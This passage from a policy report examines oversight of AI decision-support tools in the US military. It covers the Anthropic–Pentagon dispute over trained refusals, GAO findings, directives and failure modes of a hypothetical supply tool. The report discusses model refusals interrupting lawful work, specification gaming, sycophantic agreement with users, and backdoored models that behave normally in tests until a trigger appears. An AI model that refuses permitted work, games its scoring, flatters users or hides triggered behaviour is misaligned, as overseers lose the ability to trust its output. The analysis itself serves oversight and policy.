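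On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the majority held the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal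 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in work for it. The appeals ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

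The two courts described Anthropic's limits differently. Lin called the usage policy a purely contractual limit, while Katsas relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model. Both can be right, because the policy and the training are separate limits. Neither description shows that Claude Gov would refuse an officer's request for help with a banned use.

The appeals ruling matters more for other vendors. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, and on the majority's reading any such refusal could count as manipulation. In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". That seems somewhat overstated, since Hegseth also had to determine that removing Claude was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive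 measure would do. Still, the ruling gives vendors a reason to remove refusals from the models they sell to the department, even those added because the model does the task badly.

### What other developers accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, that by 1 May 2026 the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. Annett and Giordano (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that it had already planned in January to put xAI's Grok models on classified and unclassified networks.

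Since Hegseth's strategy requires the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, Google and xAI presumably accepted it. But the clause governs only what the customer may do, so a supplier could accept it and still keep some refusals trained into its model or do its own monitoring. The clause therefore doesn't establish how Google's models behave on a classified network.

OpenAI seems to have reached an arrangement of this kind. It announced a deal with the Pentagon as the department broke with Anthropic, and reportedly agreed with the department on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted in Judge Lin's order, though he was writing about a rival within hours of the break. How much the layer protects depends on whether it can block anything and who sees its alerts. Claude Gov's monitoring is weaker than the commercial kind in both respects.

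OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says operational decisions belong to the government. Techdirt, citing a partial transcript obtained by CNBC, quotes him telling employees who might approve of the strikes on Iran but not of the Venezuela operation: "You don't get to weigh in on that." Amodei agrees that the military makes the operational decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he says Anthropic's two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas". So Anthropic's dispute with the department is about whether a supplier may exclude a whole category of lawful use in advance.

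### Who should set the limits?

The department's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can ban a use of AI, but Anthropic's leaders are unelected. If each supplier sets its own rules, an officer using a portal with models from several companies has to know which company's rules apply. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful uses of a tool that a mission depends on. If a model refuses to calculate an ammunition load, the trucks leave late even if the developer had good motives and no intent to sabotage.

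Vendors argue that the maker of a product knows things about it that the buyer doesn't. In an email to Michael on 15 January, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from doubts about the department's operational expertise. Similarly, a company that rates its truck for ten tonnes can refuse to certify it for fifteen without claiming a veto over the army. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, the usual remedy when a buyer dislikes a seller's terms.

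The accusation that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations looks weak, because a company cannot veto a use mid-operation if it can neither see nor stop it. The department's worry about trained refusals is stronger. The model can refuse a request and interrupt work without anyone at the company deciding to, and the user may not discover this until they urgently need an answer.

The department's principle also works better for some limits than for others. Legislatures already decide whom the government may watch, although Anthropic argues that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. But hardly any law sets an acceptable error rate for supply work, so if the law alone sets the limits, little restricts the use of an unreliable model for that work unless the military adds its own rules.

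### Ethical limits and reliability limits

Harris and Cho explain that Anthropic has different reasons for banning the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The company says today's models are not "reliable enough" for the weapons, and it considers the surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

The two kinds of limit can be separated by what evidence would lift them. Good enough test results should end a ban based on reliability, but they wouldn't persuade someone who thinks mass surveillance is wrong, since a more accurate system might be even worse. The two kinds overlap somewhat, because Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a claim about reliability.

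Only a limit based on reliability resembles a product-safety warning, because it rests on a factual claim that the department can check by testing the model on its own tasks. If the tests go well, the department has a good reason to ask the supplier to lift the limit. The department can't test a limit based on ethics in this way, so if the two disagree about one, they may have to stop doing business.

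Even a ban based on reliability goes further than a warning, because it takes the choice away from the buyer. A supplier could instead accept "any lawful use" and give the department a written list of tasks on which the model fails or has not been tested. The department would still decide whether to use the model for those tasks, and the official who went ahead would know the risk. This would not settle the argument about surveillance, but it would preserve most of the safety value of a reliability limit.

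Neither of Anthropic's bans affects Packhorse, because both allow a planner to ask about fuel or shells. A plain statement that nobody has tested the model on ammunition demand would help the planner more than the bans do, and an "any lawful use" clause neither forbids nor requires such a statement.

### What a vendor cannot see

Once Anthropic has handed Claude Gov to the department or one of its main contractors, Anthropic cannot access the model, change it, switch it off or read the prompts. The department and the model's hosting companies test each new version. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests, but it responds to the feedback it receives.

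This isolation keeps stock levels and plans secret and prevents anyone at the company from altering the model during an operation. The model also doesn't change on its own, so a test result from March still describes the same model in June, although the model may be doing different work by then.

But isolation makes faults harder to find and slower to fix. Suppose the model behind Packhorse's chat window misreads a certain kind of delivery record and counts one fuel delivery twice. If retailers were using the model, several might complain, and the developer could compare their examples and find the pattern. On a classified network, a clerk might correct the order and carry on. The developer would hear about the fault only if the clerk reported it and an official passed the report on through the contractor. If the delivery record was secret, the developer might receive only a description of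 the problem and be unable to reproduce it.

Even if a developer found the cause of a fault, it could not patch the deployed copy. According to Judge Lin, Anthropic would have to train a replacement model, which the department and the hosting companies would then have to test. The military copy would keep the fault until they approved the replacement, possibly long after the developer had fixed it for retailers. A proposed Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers would not solve this by itself, because suppliers can only report incidents they know about.

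Anthropic told the court that, apart from the contract dispute, it had "only ever received positive feedback" from its government customers on Claude's performance. Claude may well have performed well, but a company that cannot see its model's failures would also hear only praise if complaints never reached it.

Vendors' lack of visibility into military use also weakens their claim to know best. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and how the model behaved in its own tests, but the department knows what its staff ask and which answers turned out wrong. Judging whether the model is reliable enough for a particular military task requires both kinds of knowledge.

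A vendor that cannot see how its model is used can still ask about it. But when an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, Michael cited this as one of his reasons for calling the company a national security threat. The administrative record does not show whether the executive doubted that the operation was right or that Claude could do the job. If the doubt was about Claude's ability, the executive was raising a question any manufacturer should ask about its product, and other suppliers now have a reason not to ask it.

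## Who oversees these tools inside a military?

An army that buys Packhorse has to oversee the tool itself, because the EU AI Act excludes military use and the vendor can't see into a classified network. Many people in and around a military could do this, and some have powers that a civilian regulator lacks. But most of them belong to the organisation that wants to use the tool, and the American rules they would apply to a supply forecast are largely guidance.

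### What each overseer can see, demand and stop

The table compares European civilian oversight with American military oversight. A regulator's powers depend on the duties the law places on a product, and the law places few duties on a tool that restocks filling stations.

| Overseer | Can see | Can demand | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian regulator | The maker's documents, and sometimes the code | Corrections | Sale or use of a product that breaks the rules |
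| Outside auditor | Whatever the client or the law opens to it | Fixes before it signs off | Nothing directly, but it can refuse a certificate |
| Court | Evidence that the parties must disclose | Compensation or a change of conduct | A use, by injunction |
| Affected person | How the tool treated them | An answer, sometimes an explanation | Nothing alone, but a complaint can bring in a regulator or a court |
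| Chain of command | Use in its own units, including secret data | Reports, checks and training | Use in those units, at once |
| Programme office | The contract, test results and reported faults | Fixes that the contract covers | New versions and further purchases |
| Military legal adviser | Plans and questions that staff bring | Usually nothing, since the role is to advise | Nothing directly, since the commander decides |
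| Inspector general | Almost any record | Answers to questions and a response to recommendations | Nothing directly |
| Legislature | What the department reports and what its own auditors find | Reports and testimony | A use or its funding, by law |

The chain of command can act fastest. If a commander learns that Packhorse has been counting fuel deliveries twice, the staff can go back to counting by hand that afternoon, without a hearing or the maker's consent.

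Before anyone can suspend a faulty tool, somebody has to notice the fault. Staff at one depot see only their own orders, and the fault may show up only when orders from ten depots are compared. The programme office, which buys and maintains the software, is better placed to make that comparison, but it is under pressure to deliver on time. The commander who would have to suspend the tool often needs the convoy to leave. A retailer's managers have the same conflict of interest, which is one reason civilian oversight includes outsiders who don't share it.

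Legal advisers reviewing a strike plan will ask about civilians near the target, but they have little law to apply to a fuel forecast.

The gap is widest for the people harmed by a bad forecast. If a bad Packhorse forecast leaves a crew stranded under fire, the crew can complain to their superiors or to an inspector general. They generally can't sue the government, because the US Supreme Court held in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that troops can't claim for injuries that arise from their service. Vendors have much better access to the courts. Anthropic got two courts to examine the Pentagon's reasons for excluding Claude, but a soldier who thinks the software ordered too little fuel has no comparable recourse.

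Inspectors general can read secret records, though in the United States the Secretary of Defense may block an inquiry that touches sensitive operational plans and must then tell Congress. The Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) evaluated CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, and found that it was overdue in producing both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI adoption strategy. DoD OIG reported that other offices were therefore unsure what CDAO was responsible for, and that there was confusion between CDAO and the department's chief information office. By publication, the inspectors had closed one part of their recommendations, and the other part had an agreed or proposed remedy. They could press for missing documents but could not halt a tool while they waited.

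Civilian overseers have had trouble getting documents from the Pentagon too. The department missed the 30 September 2025 deadline for the compliance plan that the White House budget office requires, and said it was working to post its documents later, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*. Several civilian agencies were also late.

### Five principles, six tenets and 64 tasks

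The Pentagon's Responsible AI programme began with five ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. The principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply to both combat and non-combat uses, so they cover Packhorse in a peacetime depot as well as in a campaign plan.

Some of these principles have concrete consequences for a supply tool. Reliability means that a system has an explicit, well-defined use and that the department tests it within that use. An army that had tested Packhorse on peacetime orders for filters would have to test it again before relying on it for wartime fuel. Traceability calls for data sources and methods that people can audit, so a planner should be able to find out how old the last stock count is. Governability means that people can detect a system's unintended behaviour and switch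 the system off. The ability to switch it off is of little use to a depot whose staff have forgotten how to order supplies without it.

In May 2021 the deputy secretary reaffirmed the principles and added six tenets for putting them into practice. They cover governance, troops' trust in the systems they use, system life cycles, system requirements, cooperation with allies and other partners, and the workforce. In 2022 an implementation plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, broke the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. Under this plan CDAO writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out with staff and money they must find themselves, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

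The tenets have weak legal force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO study, describes them as a memo and "not a department instruction" in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The department has signalled that its staff should follow them, but a project manager does not violate an order by failing to do so. Other rules, such as those on testing and cybersecurity, still bind the project.

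The meaning of "Responsible AI" has also shifted. According to GAO, the January 2026 strategy "clarified" that the term means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. An official who cites Responsible AI today might mean the duty to test a forecast within its defined use or the removal of a vendor's restrictions.

### The framework that the White House withdrew

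For about twenty months, a framework firmer than guidance governed AI in national security systems. The Biden administration issued it in October 2024 alongside a memorandum, NSM-25. The framework took into account how much a decision relied on the AI's output, so its risk assessments could apply to an advisory tool.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NSPM-11 also rescinded the guidance associated with NSM-25, which would include the framework. The new memorandum's policy has four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, AI systems should be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and safe from unauthorised interference. A programme office also needs to know what evidence would show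 that Packhorse meets these aims. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that the four headings will become contract requirements.

According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), agencies must ensure that nobody, including a vendor, can without prior approval disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on. This would stop the maker of a supply tool such as Packhorse from pushing an untested update overnight, but it would also stop the maker from pushing a repair that quickly.

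Observers disagree about whether the memorandum loosens or tightens oversight of AI. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses it of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), reads it, together with an executive order issued the same week, as a turn towards caution after a period in which AI companies were relatively unconstrained. Both readings are partly right, since the memorandum tightens the government's control over its suppliers but removes checks that the previous administration had placed on the government itself. For advisory tools, the removal of those checks seems to matter more than the tighter control over suppliers.

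### Why the weapons directive misses most advice

The Pentagon has a binding policy with a demanding review, but it concerns weapons. Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, governs "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

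Most such weapons need approval from some of the department's most senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part both times. They review, among other things, whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

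A decision-support tool normally falls outside this review because it usually isn't part of a weapon and a person makes the decision. Even a weapon is considered semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and the senior review does not apply to it unless it also has an autonomous mode. Software that ranks strike options is further outside the review's scope, and software that forecasts the fuel for those strikes is further outside still.

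The directive's test is whether a machine acts without a person. It does not measure how much a person's decision depended on a machine's advice, so if an officer approves forty recommendations an hour without reading them, each approval still counts as a human decision.

The department reported 378 AI uses in February 2026, and its under secretaries should not have to review minor ones, such as those involving truck filters. Advisory tools lack an intermediate step, in which somebody well below that level must carry out a review that grows stricter as the possible harm grows.

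The directive may already be out of date. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told senators in May 2026 that it "absolutely needs updating" because of threats from adversaries and lessons from Iran, and gave mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and missile defence as examples. New Kerala's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026) reports that President Trump's June memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new version. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. The required update concerns autonomy in weapon systems, so the department could comply in full without mentioning supply forecasts.

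### What GAO found

At a Senate committee's request, GAO examined how the department was carrying out its Responsible AI guidance, and it published its findings on 14 October 2026. Military Times reports that 29 of the implementation plan's 64 efforts were still unfinished in April 2026, nearly four years after the plan. The count gives every effort the same weight, though naming a lead official for Responsible AI, one of the first efforts the services and agencies completed, is much easier than setting up a way to monitor a deployed model.

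In February 2026, CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized positions. That is one person for every 126 reported uses, though the division was never meant to inspect every use. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while CDAO was being restructured.

The division also runs a working council where the services and agencies settle common problems. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division was busy with other work, such as guidance on generative AI. Officials from four services or agencies said they had difficulties in those months that joint work could have eased. The council still has no charter that sets its members' duties or how often it meets, so GAO warned that it could lapse again. If it does, problems such as differing interpretations of the guidance would go unresolved, according to ExecutiveGov's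 *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

GAO also surveyed ten officials, each about one AI project in a different service or agency. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six said their teams had identified risks of using the system in an operational environment. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

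The six are probably good news, since a team that has found no risks may not have looked. The four and the three are more worrying, but weak evidence about the department as a whole. With one respondent per project, "don't know" can mean that no monitoring plan exists or that this official hasn't seen it. Some of the projects were at an early stage, according to Czyz, and a team that is still writing its requirements may not have aligned them with anything yet. The ten cases are under 3 per cent of the 378, and GAO selected them, so they don't show that 40 per cent of Pentagon AI projects depart from the tenets.

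The survey also provides little information about logistics. Public descriptions of the ten projects mention target recognition, surveillance and tactical decision-making, but none specifically mentions a supply tool. The findings on staff and on the council are more relevant to logistics, because a team building a parts-forecasting tool would turn to the same three people for help.

The department agreed to both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. Its mixed record on older recommendations is a better guide to whether it will. After a 2022 review, CDAO set up an annual check on whether the department's AI strategy needs revision, which satisfied GAO. But when GAO asked for a timeline for identifying the AI workforce, the department only partly agreed. In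 August 2024 it promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it would need more money. A year later it had not updated GAO. GAO cannot compel a department to act, so in October 2026 it asked Congress to consider doing so.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology rejects that trade-off, telling Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". For supply tools, Daniels seems closer to the truth, because the main harm from an unreliable forecast is that the army runs out of something. But Hegseth has a point about time, since checks need people and an army at war may reasonably prefer a rough forecast today to a tested one next year.

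### An office with two jobs

On 13 November 2026 the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order in September required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Its programmes continue unchanged. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that Marine Corps guidance under the same order leaves responsible-use rules unchanged.

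CDAO's place in the hierarchy matters more than its name. Until August 2025, it reported to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. A defence official promised at the time that the move would not create "additional review layers", according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*.

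The office is mainly responsible for overseeing AI policy, but it also has to spread AI through the force. It supports Maven, the platform used for both targeting and logistics, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* gives its mission as enabling an "SI-First" military. Civilian governments have learned to be wary of combining these roles. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. Separating the two roles also has a drawback, since an office that helps run Maven will know more about its faults than a separate inspectorate would. But three people are a small check on everyone else in the office whose job is to get tools into use.

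Members of Congress from both parties have raised concerns about oversight. Don Bacon, a Republican, complained at a hearing in May 2025 that the department often lacks clarity about who is responsible for what. In September 2026, three Democratic senators wrote that agencies had put the speed of adoption ahead of effective governance.

### Britain, NATO and international commitments

Britain has put its principles into a directive that Ministry of Defence staff must follow. The ministry published the directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, including software unconnected to weapons, so it would apply to a British version of Packhorse. Senior officers for Responsible AI are accountable for the use of AI in their parts of the organisation, and they published a joint progress report, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying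 the Groundwork* (2025).

The British and American principles are similar, but ministry policy requires British project managers to complete certain steps, while the American tenets are only advice. Neither country has an outside regulator that enforces its rules, and a lack of staff can leave a directive or a memo only partly carried out.

NATO's members agreed on six principles for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO cannot send inspectors into a member's depot, so the principles matter most for what the alliance buys for itself, which since 2025 has included a version of Maven.

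The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the international commitment that best fits advisory tools. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. According to the US government, it covers weapons, decision-support tools and even payroll software. States that endorse it agree to give each system a well-defined use, test it throughout its life, keep its methods auditable and train users to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The declaration also calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, whether or not they involve weapons.

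A theatre fuel plan could well count as a high-consequence use, but each state decides that for itself. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

United Nations discussions place fewer demands on these tools. The long-running talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons concern weapons that select and engage targets. In December 2024, the General Assembly addressed military AI more broadly in a resolution affirming that international law applies throughout a system's life. The resolution covers advisory tools in principle, but it adds very little to the rules for a supply forecast.

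### Section 1513

The House of Representatives' defence bill for fiscal 2027 would supply much of the missing intermediate step. Section 1513 of the May 2026 subcommittee text would give the Secretary of Defense a year to update Directive 3000.09 and any other necessary policies so that they cover AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The section, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, lists four examples: operational planning, target development, weaponeering (choosing a weapon for a target) and engagement recommendation.

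The Secretary would first set criteria for sorting systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and the consequences of error. Each category would then have its own rules for approval, oversight and authorised use. Testing and training would have to match the risk, staff would need a realistic way to override the system, and records would have to allow an audit. The policies would also need a procedure for fielding a tool quickly after a material change in its software, model, data or operational context. This procedure would suit Packhorse, because moving the tool from a peacetime depot to a theatre plan changes its operational context even if its code stays the same.

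Twice a year until the end of 2032, the Secretary would have to report to the defence committees which systems the department had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them, which is more than Congress learns now. The section does not require the reports to be made public, and it does not require the department to suspend anything while it writes the new policies.

The neighbouring section 1512 would have CDAO set up a framework for rapidly deploying AI models on shared platforms, with a registry of each system's versions, performance, security status and compliance. The registry could help a programme office find every unit that uses a faulty version. But the only measurements the section requires are of how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a system, and programmes that report only these times will tend to concentrate on reducing them.

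Other proposals focus more on weapons. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes bills from three other senators. Adam Schiff's would require a human commander's authority over AI-enabled weapons, records of how targets were chosen and a new review after significant changes to the AI. It mentions logistics only where it applies its limits on matters such as profiling and personal data to the support that the department gives other agencies. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress in October to write robust guardrails into the final defence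 bill.

None of this was law in mid-November 2026. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the House and Senate still had to agree on a common text and pass it, and the bill's future was uncertain. Democrats had just won control of both chambers from January, and the two parties were far apart on total defence spending and on Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the separate spending legislation to "get resolved at the same time", as quoted in Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Negotiators could still change or remove Section 1513. If it became law in December, the new policies would be due at the end of 2027.

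Whether the text would cover a logistics tool depends on how the tool is used. It almost certainly would not cover Packhorse ordering filters for a depot at home, since no decision about force depends on that order. It probably would cover Packhorse when used in a theatre campaign plan, because the text names operational planning and the fuel forecast helps determine how many strikes the force can sustain. There is also a good case for covering the Marine Corps estimator that shows commanders whether a unit can support an operation, when that operation involves fighting.

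A tool that moves from one use to the other is hard to classify. The section applies to systems "intended" to influence decisions on force, and the army bought Packhorse to order spare parts. If planners start copying its fuel forecasts into the campaign plan, the department could argue that nobody intended the tool for that purpose, and the forecasts would then shape the campaign without review under the new policy. The Secretary could close this gap by sorting systems according to their actual use. The bill allows this, because it lists mission context among the factors, but does not clearly require it.

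## How do the tools fail, and does human review catch the errors?

Militaries mostly rely on the person who approves a recommendation to catch the tool's mistakes. Some mistakes are easy to catch, such as a proposal from Packhorse to order ten times the usual amount of fuel. But a forecast based on last week's stock count may look normal.

The mistakes also depend on the software. Wood and colleagues want people to stop criticising military "AI" in general, because a fair criticism of one system may not apply to another. Packhorse combines a reorder formula, a learned model that forecasts demand, and a chat window. Only the chat window can write a false sentence, such as one reporting a delivery that doesn't exist, but the learned model can still badly misjudge next month's demand.

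### How a supply tool goes wrong

Old and missing data are probably the most common cause of bad forecasts. Predictive maintenance, which uses sensor readings and repair records to replace parts before they fail, only works if someone can get the readings off the vehicle. In GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit of this practice, Army aviation officials reported having too few portable computers to collect the data and no replacement for obsolete memory cards. The Navy had increased some sensor readings from one an hour to one a second, but its ships had limited bandwidth for sending them ashore.

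A gap in the data does more harm if the software reads it as a zero. The fuel site in the earlier Packhorse example uses 10,000 litres a day and should reorder when stock falls to 35,000. Suppose three of the last seven daily reports never arrived, and Packhorse recorded zero consumption for those days. It would estimate daily use at about 5,700 litres and would not propose an order until stock fell to about 22,100. Delivery takes three days, so the site would have no fuel for about 19 hours. The planner would see nothing wrong on the approval screen, because Packhorse had applied the formula correctly to the recorded numbers.

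A learned model also makes errors when conditions differ from its training data. If Packhorse learned how often trucks need new air filters from exercises in northern Germany, it will underestimate demand in a desert until enough new records come in. A mechanic who has served in a desert would probably catch that mistake. A change in how the enemy fights is harder to spot from a depot. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a tool whose developers rewarded it for advice consistent with existing doctrine. It might do badly against an opponent who uses irregular tactics.

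Opponents can also deceive the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish between corrupting the data a model learns from and feeding it false data once it is in use. They also describe tampering that makes a model behave normally in tests and switch behaviour when a particular trigger appears. But an enemy may not need to tamper with the software or its data. If the enemy stages small attacks along one road for two weeks, ammunition use there goes up, and Packhorse, working from accurate stock records, sends more shells to that sector while the main attack comes somewhere else. Human quartermasters fall for feints too, though they may have read an intelligence report that Packhorse never received.

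Sometimes the software does what its developers rewarded, but they rewarded the wrong thing. Suppose the army scores Packhorse by the share of requests it fills on time. If a unit asks for 95 filters and five engines, Packhorse can score 95 per cent without delivering any engines, leaving five trucks unable to move. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this specification gaming. Their own example is a targeting tool that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm.

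Language models add the risk of fluent but false text. US forces sort supplies into numbered classes, in which fuel is Class III and ammunition is Class V. A model that confused the two could report the ammunition stock as fuel, using real numbers from the records. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that Col. John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force's experiments with planning software, warns that language models may lack training in military jargon and acronyms. Models also tend to agree with their users, so an officer who asks one to confirm that there is enough fuel may get a yes when a neutral question would have produced a warning.

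### Twenty years of predicting breakdowns

Predictive maintenance has the longest public record of any use in military logistics. The Pentagon first told the services to adopt it in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that they had made limited progress and did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts, although the department was spending nearly $90 billion a year to maintain weapon systems.

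The services did report successes. Sensors on an Army Apache helicopter detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within a few hours, and the commander responsible said the detection may have saved two lives. The Marine Corps said its amphibious vehicles spent 32 per cent less time out of action after 18 months of predictive maintenance. The Navy credited its tool for F/A-18 and related jets with an 80 per cent fall in episodes in which pilots lacked oxygen or lost cabin pressure.

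The services reported all these results themselves, and the results are hard to compare. The Army reported that it avoided $215 million in costs on Black Hawk helicopters over six years and moved 5,324 maintenance hours to more urgent work. For its Chinook battalions, it reported $24 million and 6,237 hours. The reported Black Hawk savings were about nine times larger, even though fewer hours were moved. The price of the parts may explain the difference, but we can't tell from the totals. Army officials told GAO that they had neither a specific metric nor enough historical data to show that the forecasts had improved readiness.

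Savings are also a poor measure of a tool's errors. A tool can miss a part that is about to fail, or flag one that is healthy. C3 AI's *Enterprise AI for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2023), marketing material from the company whose platform runs the Air Force's maintenance software, claims 92 per cent accuracy for "alerts scored" and hundreds of detected failures. The accuracy figure covers only alerts, so it leaves out the failures the tool missed. If 100 parts are about to fail and a tool raises 25 alerts, 23 of them correct, its alerts are 92 per cent accurate even though it has missed 77 failures.

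The Navy was the only service with metrics designed for predictive maintenance. In a trial on the F/A-18, it aimed to cut unplanned repairs to 20 per cent of maintenance and to increase predictive maintenance by 26 per cent. These goals have the same weakness as Packhorse's score for filling requests, since a squadron could make progress on both goals by replacing good parts early. That would take extra spares, which some units don't have. Air Force officials told GAO that they had no additional spares to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker. The Navy's later plans also track maintenance hours per flight hour and the time between failures, which are harder to improve by wasting parts.

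By January 2026, GAO had closed nine of its 16 recommendations as implemented. All four services had put someone in charge, and all except the Marine Corps had a plan that satisfied GAO. Six of the seven open recommendations are for the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force to set measurable goals or monitor results. The Army expected to have its metrics in 2027.

Meanwhile, the tools have spread. In July 2026 the official in charge of Air Force engines said his office was using maintenance software on three engine types, including the F100, which powers fighters (Janes, 2026). *PANDA*, a U.S. Air Force web page about its maintenance system, claims that the programme saves thousands of maintenance hours a year. But Brig. Gen. William Ottati, who oversees the service's mobility aircraft, said the Air Force had its "foot in the pool" and needed to go deeper (DefenseScoop, 2026). As of January, the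 Air Force had not shown GAO how it would measure the results.

### Battle plans in eight seconds

The best public numbers on machine-made plans come from a series of US Air Force experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, software teams from industry and the Air Force have about two weeks to build a tool, which military operators then try in a simulated battle. The plans are for combat, but they must also account for fuel, refuelling and which bases aircraft can fly from.

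The table gives the service's own figures and statements by its officers. MASH is a 2026 follow-up that links several tools together.

| Experiment | Human staff | With software | Workable plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy "on par" with humans |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes to produce plans | Under a minute | Humans 48%, best software 97% |
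| MASH, May 2026 | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six taskings in that time | No figure reported |

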